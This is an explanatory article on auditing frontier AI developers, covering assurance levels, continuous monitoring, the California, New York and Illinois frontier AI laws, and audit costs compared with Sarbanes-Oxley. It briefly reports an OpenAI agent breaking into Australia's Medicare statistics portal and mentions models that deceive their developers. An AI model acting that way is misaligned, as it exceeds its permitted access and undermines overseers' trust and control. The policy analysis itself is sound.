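An AAL-1 audit can reveal that a model readily helps with cyberattacks, but it can't show whether staff follow the company's written policies. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and can detect carelessness or selective reporting, but they could still miss a secret project. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to expose even a small hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of such models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

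The paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time, and AAL-4 as infeasible. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 had some features of AAL-2, but it covered a single question.

Continuous monitoring becomes more important at each level. At AAL-2, it mainly confirms that the model customers use is the one the auditors tested. At AAL-3, it has to show that earlier conclusions still hold. Buying an automated feed isn't enough for a company to reach a high level, because the auditors also need the authority to examine whatever looks suspicious.

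Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI. Their employers could benefit if more companies bought audits.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models. All three require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish transparency reports about their models, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). Only Illinois also requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the start dates and reporting deadlines for California and New York.

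| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |

Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

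The audit details below come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

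The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has the required kind of framework and follows it. The bill sets no maximum level of risk. It calls for a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls" but doesn't define the term, so two auditors could examine very different things. This audit could become a formality, as an audit of a management system can.

The Illinois bill has part of a mixed schedule, with a yearly audit, reports triggered by incidents, and a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It doesn't require automated outside monitoring. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal probably would not have qualified,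 because nobody was hurt. For incidents that do qualify, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe one has happened, so the deadline does not speed up detection.

### Can AI make audits cheaper?

AI tools can search logs, compare documents with program code and draft summaries, but they save time on only part of an audit. If finding and reading documents takes 40% of the 600 hours in the invented example, and AI halves that time, the whole audit still takes 480 hours.

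Much of the remaining work is conversation. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions about why teams had built their systems the way they did, and one auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and following up. A chatbot could ask these questions, but employees might be less willing to admit a problem to it, and someone would still have to decide whether an answer was good enough.

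Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs over time, as auditors reuse the same software. But they add that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as models become more dangerous, which could cancel out the savings. Checking the AI auditor itself also costs money.

### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

A company has to build a data feed whether its tool ranks a thousand applicants or a million. The mixed schedule in the example costs €157,000 a year, which is almost 8% of revenue for a vendor that earns €2 million and less than 0.1% for one that earns €200 million.

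Financial auditing provides long-running evidence of this problem. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Many smaller companies are exempt from 404(b).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published figures on audit fees in 2006. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth over $1 billion. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows the share falling at every step up in company size. These are total audit fees, and small companies would pay proportionally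 more for an audit even without section 404. The figures are therefore good evidence that auditing has fixed costs, but they overstate the cost of section 404.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cost of the outside auditor's work. In the year a company lost its exemption from 404(b), its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then generally levelled off. The sample had only 96 companies and doesn't represent all public companies. *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho, 2025) reports that Ann Wagner, a Republican member of Congress, said 404(b) can cost a small company more than $1 million a year. That may be true of some companies, especially once they count their own staff's time, but GAO's median suggests it is not typical.

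Exempting small companies may also have a downside. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. Small companies often have weaker controls anyway, so the exemption may not be the cause, but the companies that find an outside audit hardest to afford may be among those that need it most.

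The Illinois threshold largely avoids the problem. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, a much smaller share than small public companies paid for their financial audits. The AI Act covers many smaller firms and offers them some help. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes how small companies get priority access to sandboxes, where they can test systems under a regulator's supervision. Companies with fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in turnover may use a simpler quality management system.

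Some small firms also use automated compliance checkers, which *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes as an economical response to the firms' lack of legal expertise. A checker can identify which documents the Act requires from a vendor, but it can't use them to detect whether the ranking tool has started to treat women worse since last month.

Company size is a poor guide to how much monitoring a tool needs. A vendor with eight employees could rank applicants for a national supermarket chain, and a fault in its tool would hurt as many people as the same fault in a large vendor's. Regulators could instead base the frequency of checks on the number of people affected and the harm a fault could do, and let small vendors share monitoring software. If ten vendors shared the €60,000 software in the example, each would pay €6,000, plus the cost of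 connecting its own tool. The extra cost of the mixed schedule would then fall from €109,000 to about €55,000 a year. That is well below the €215,000 that broad checks would be worth, but slightly more than the €51,000 for checks that catch only one in five types of fault.
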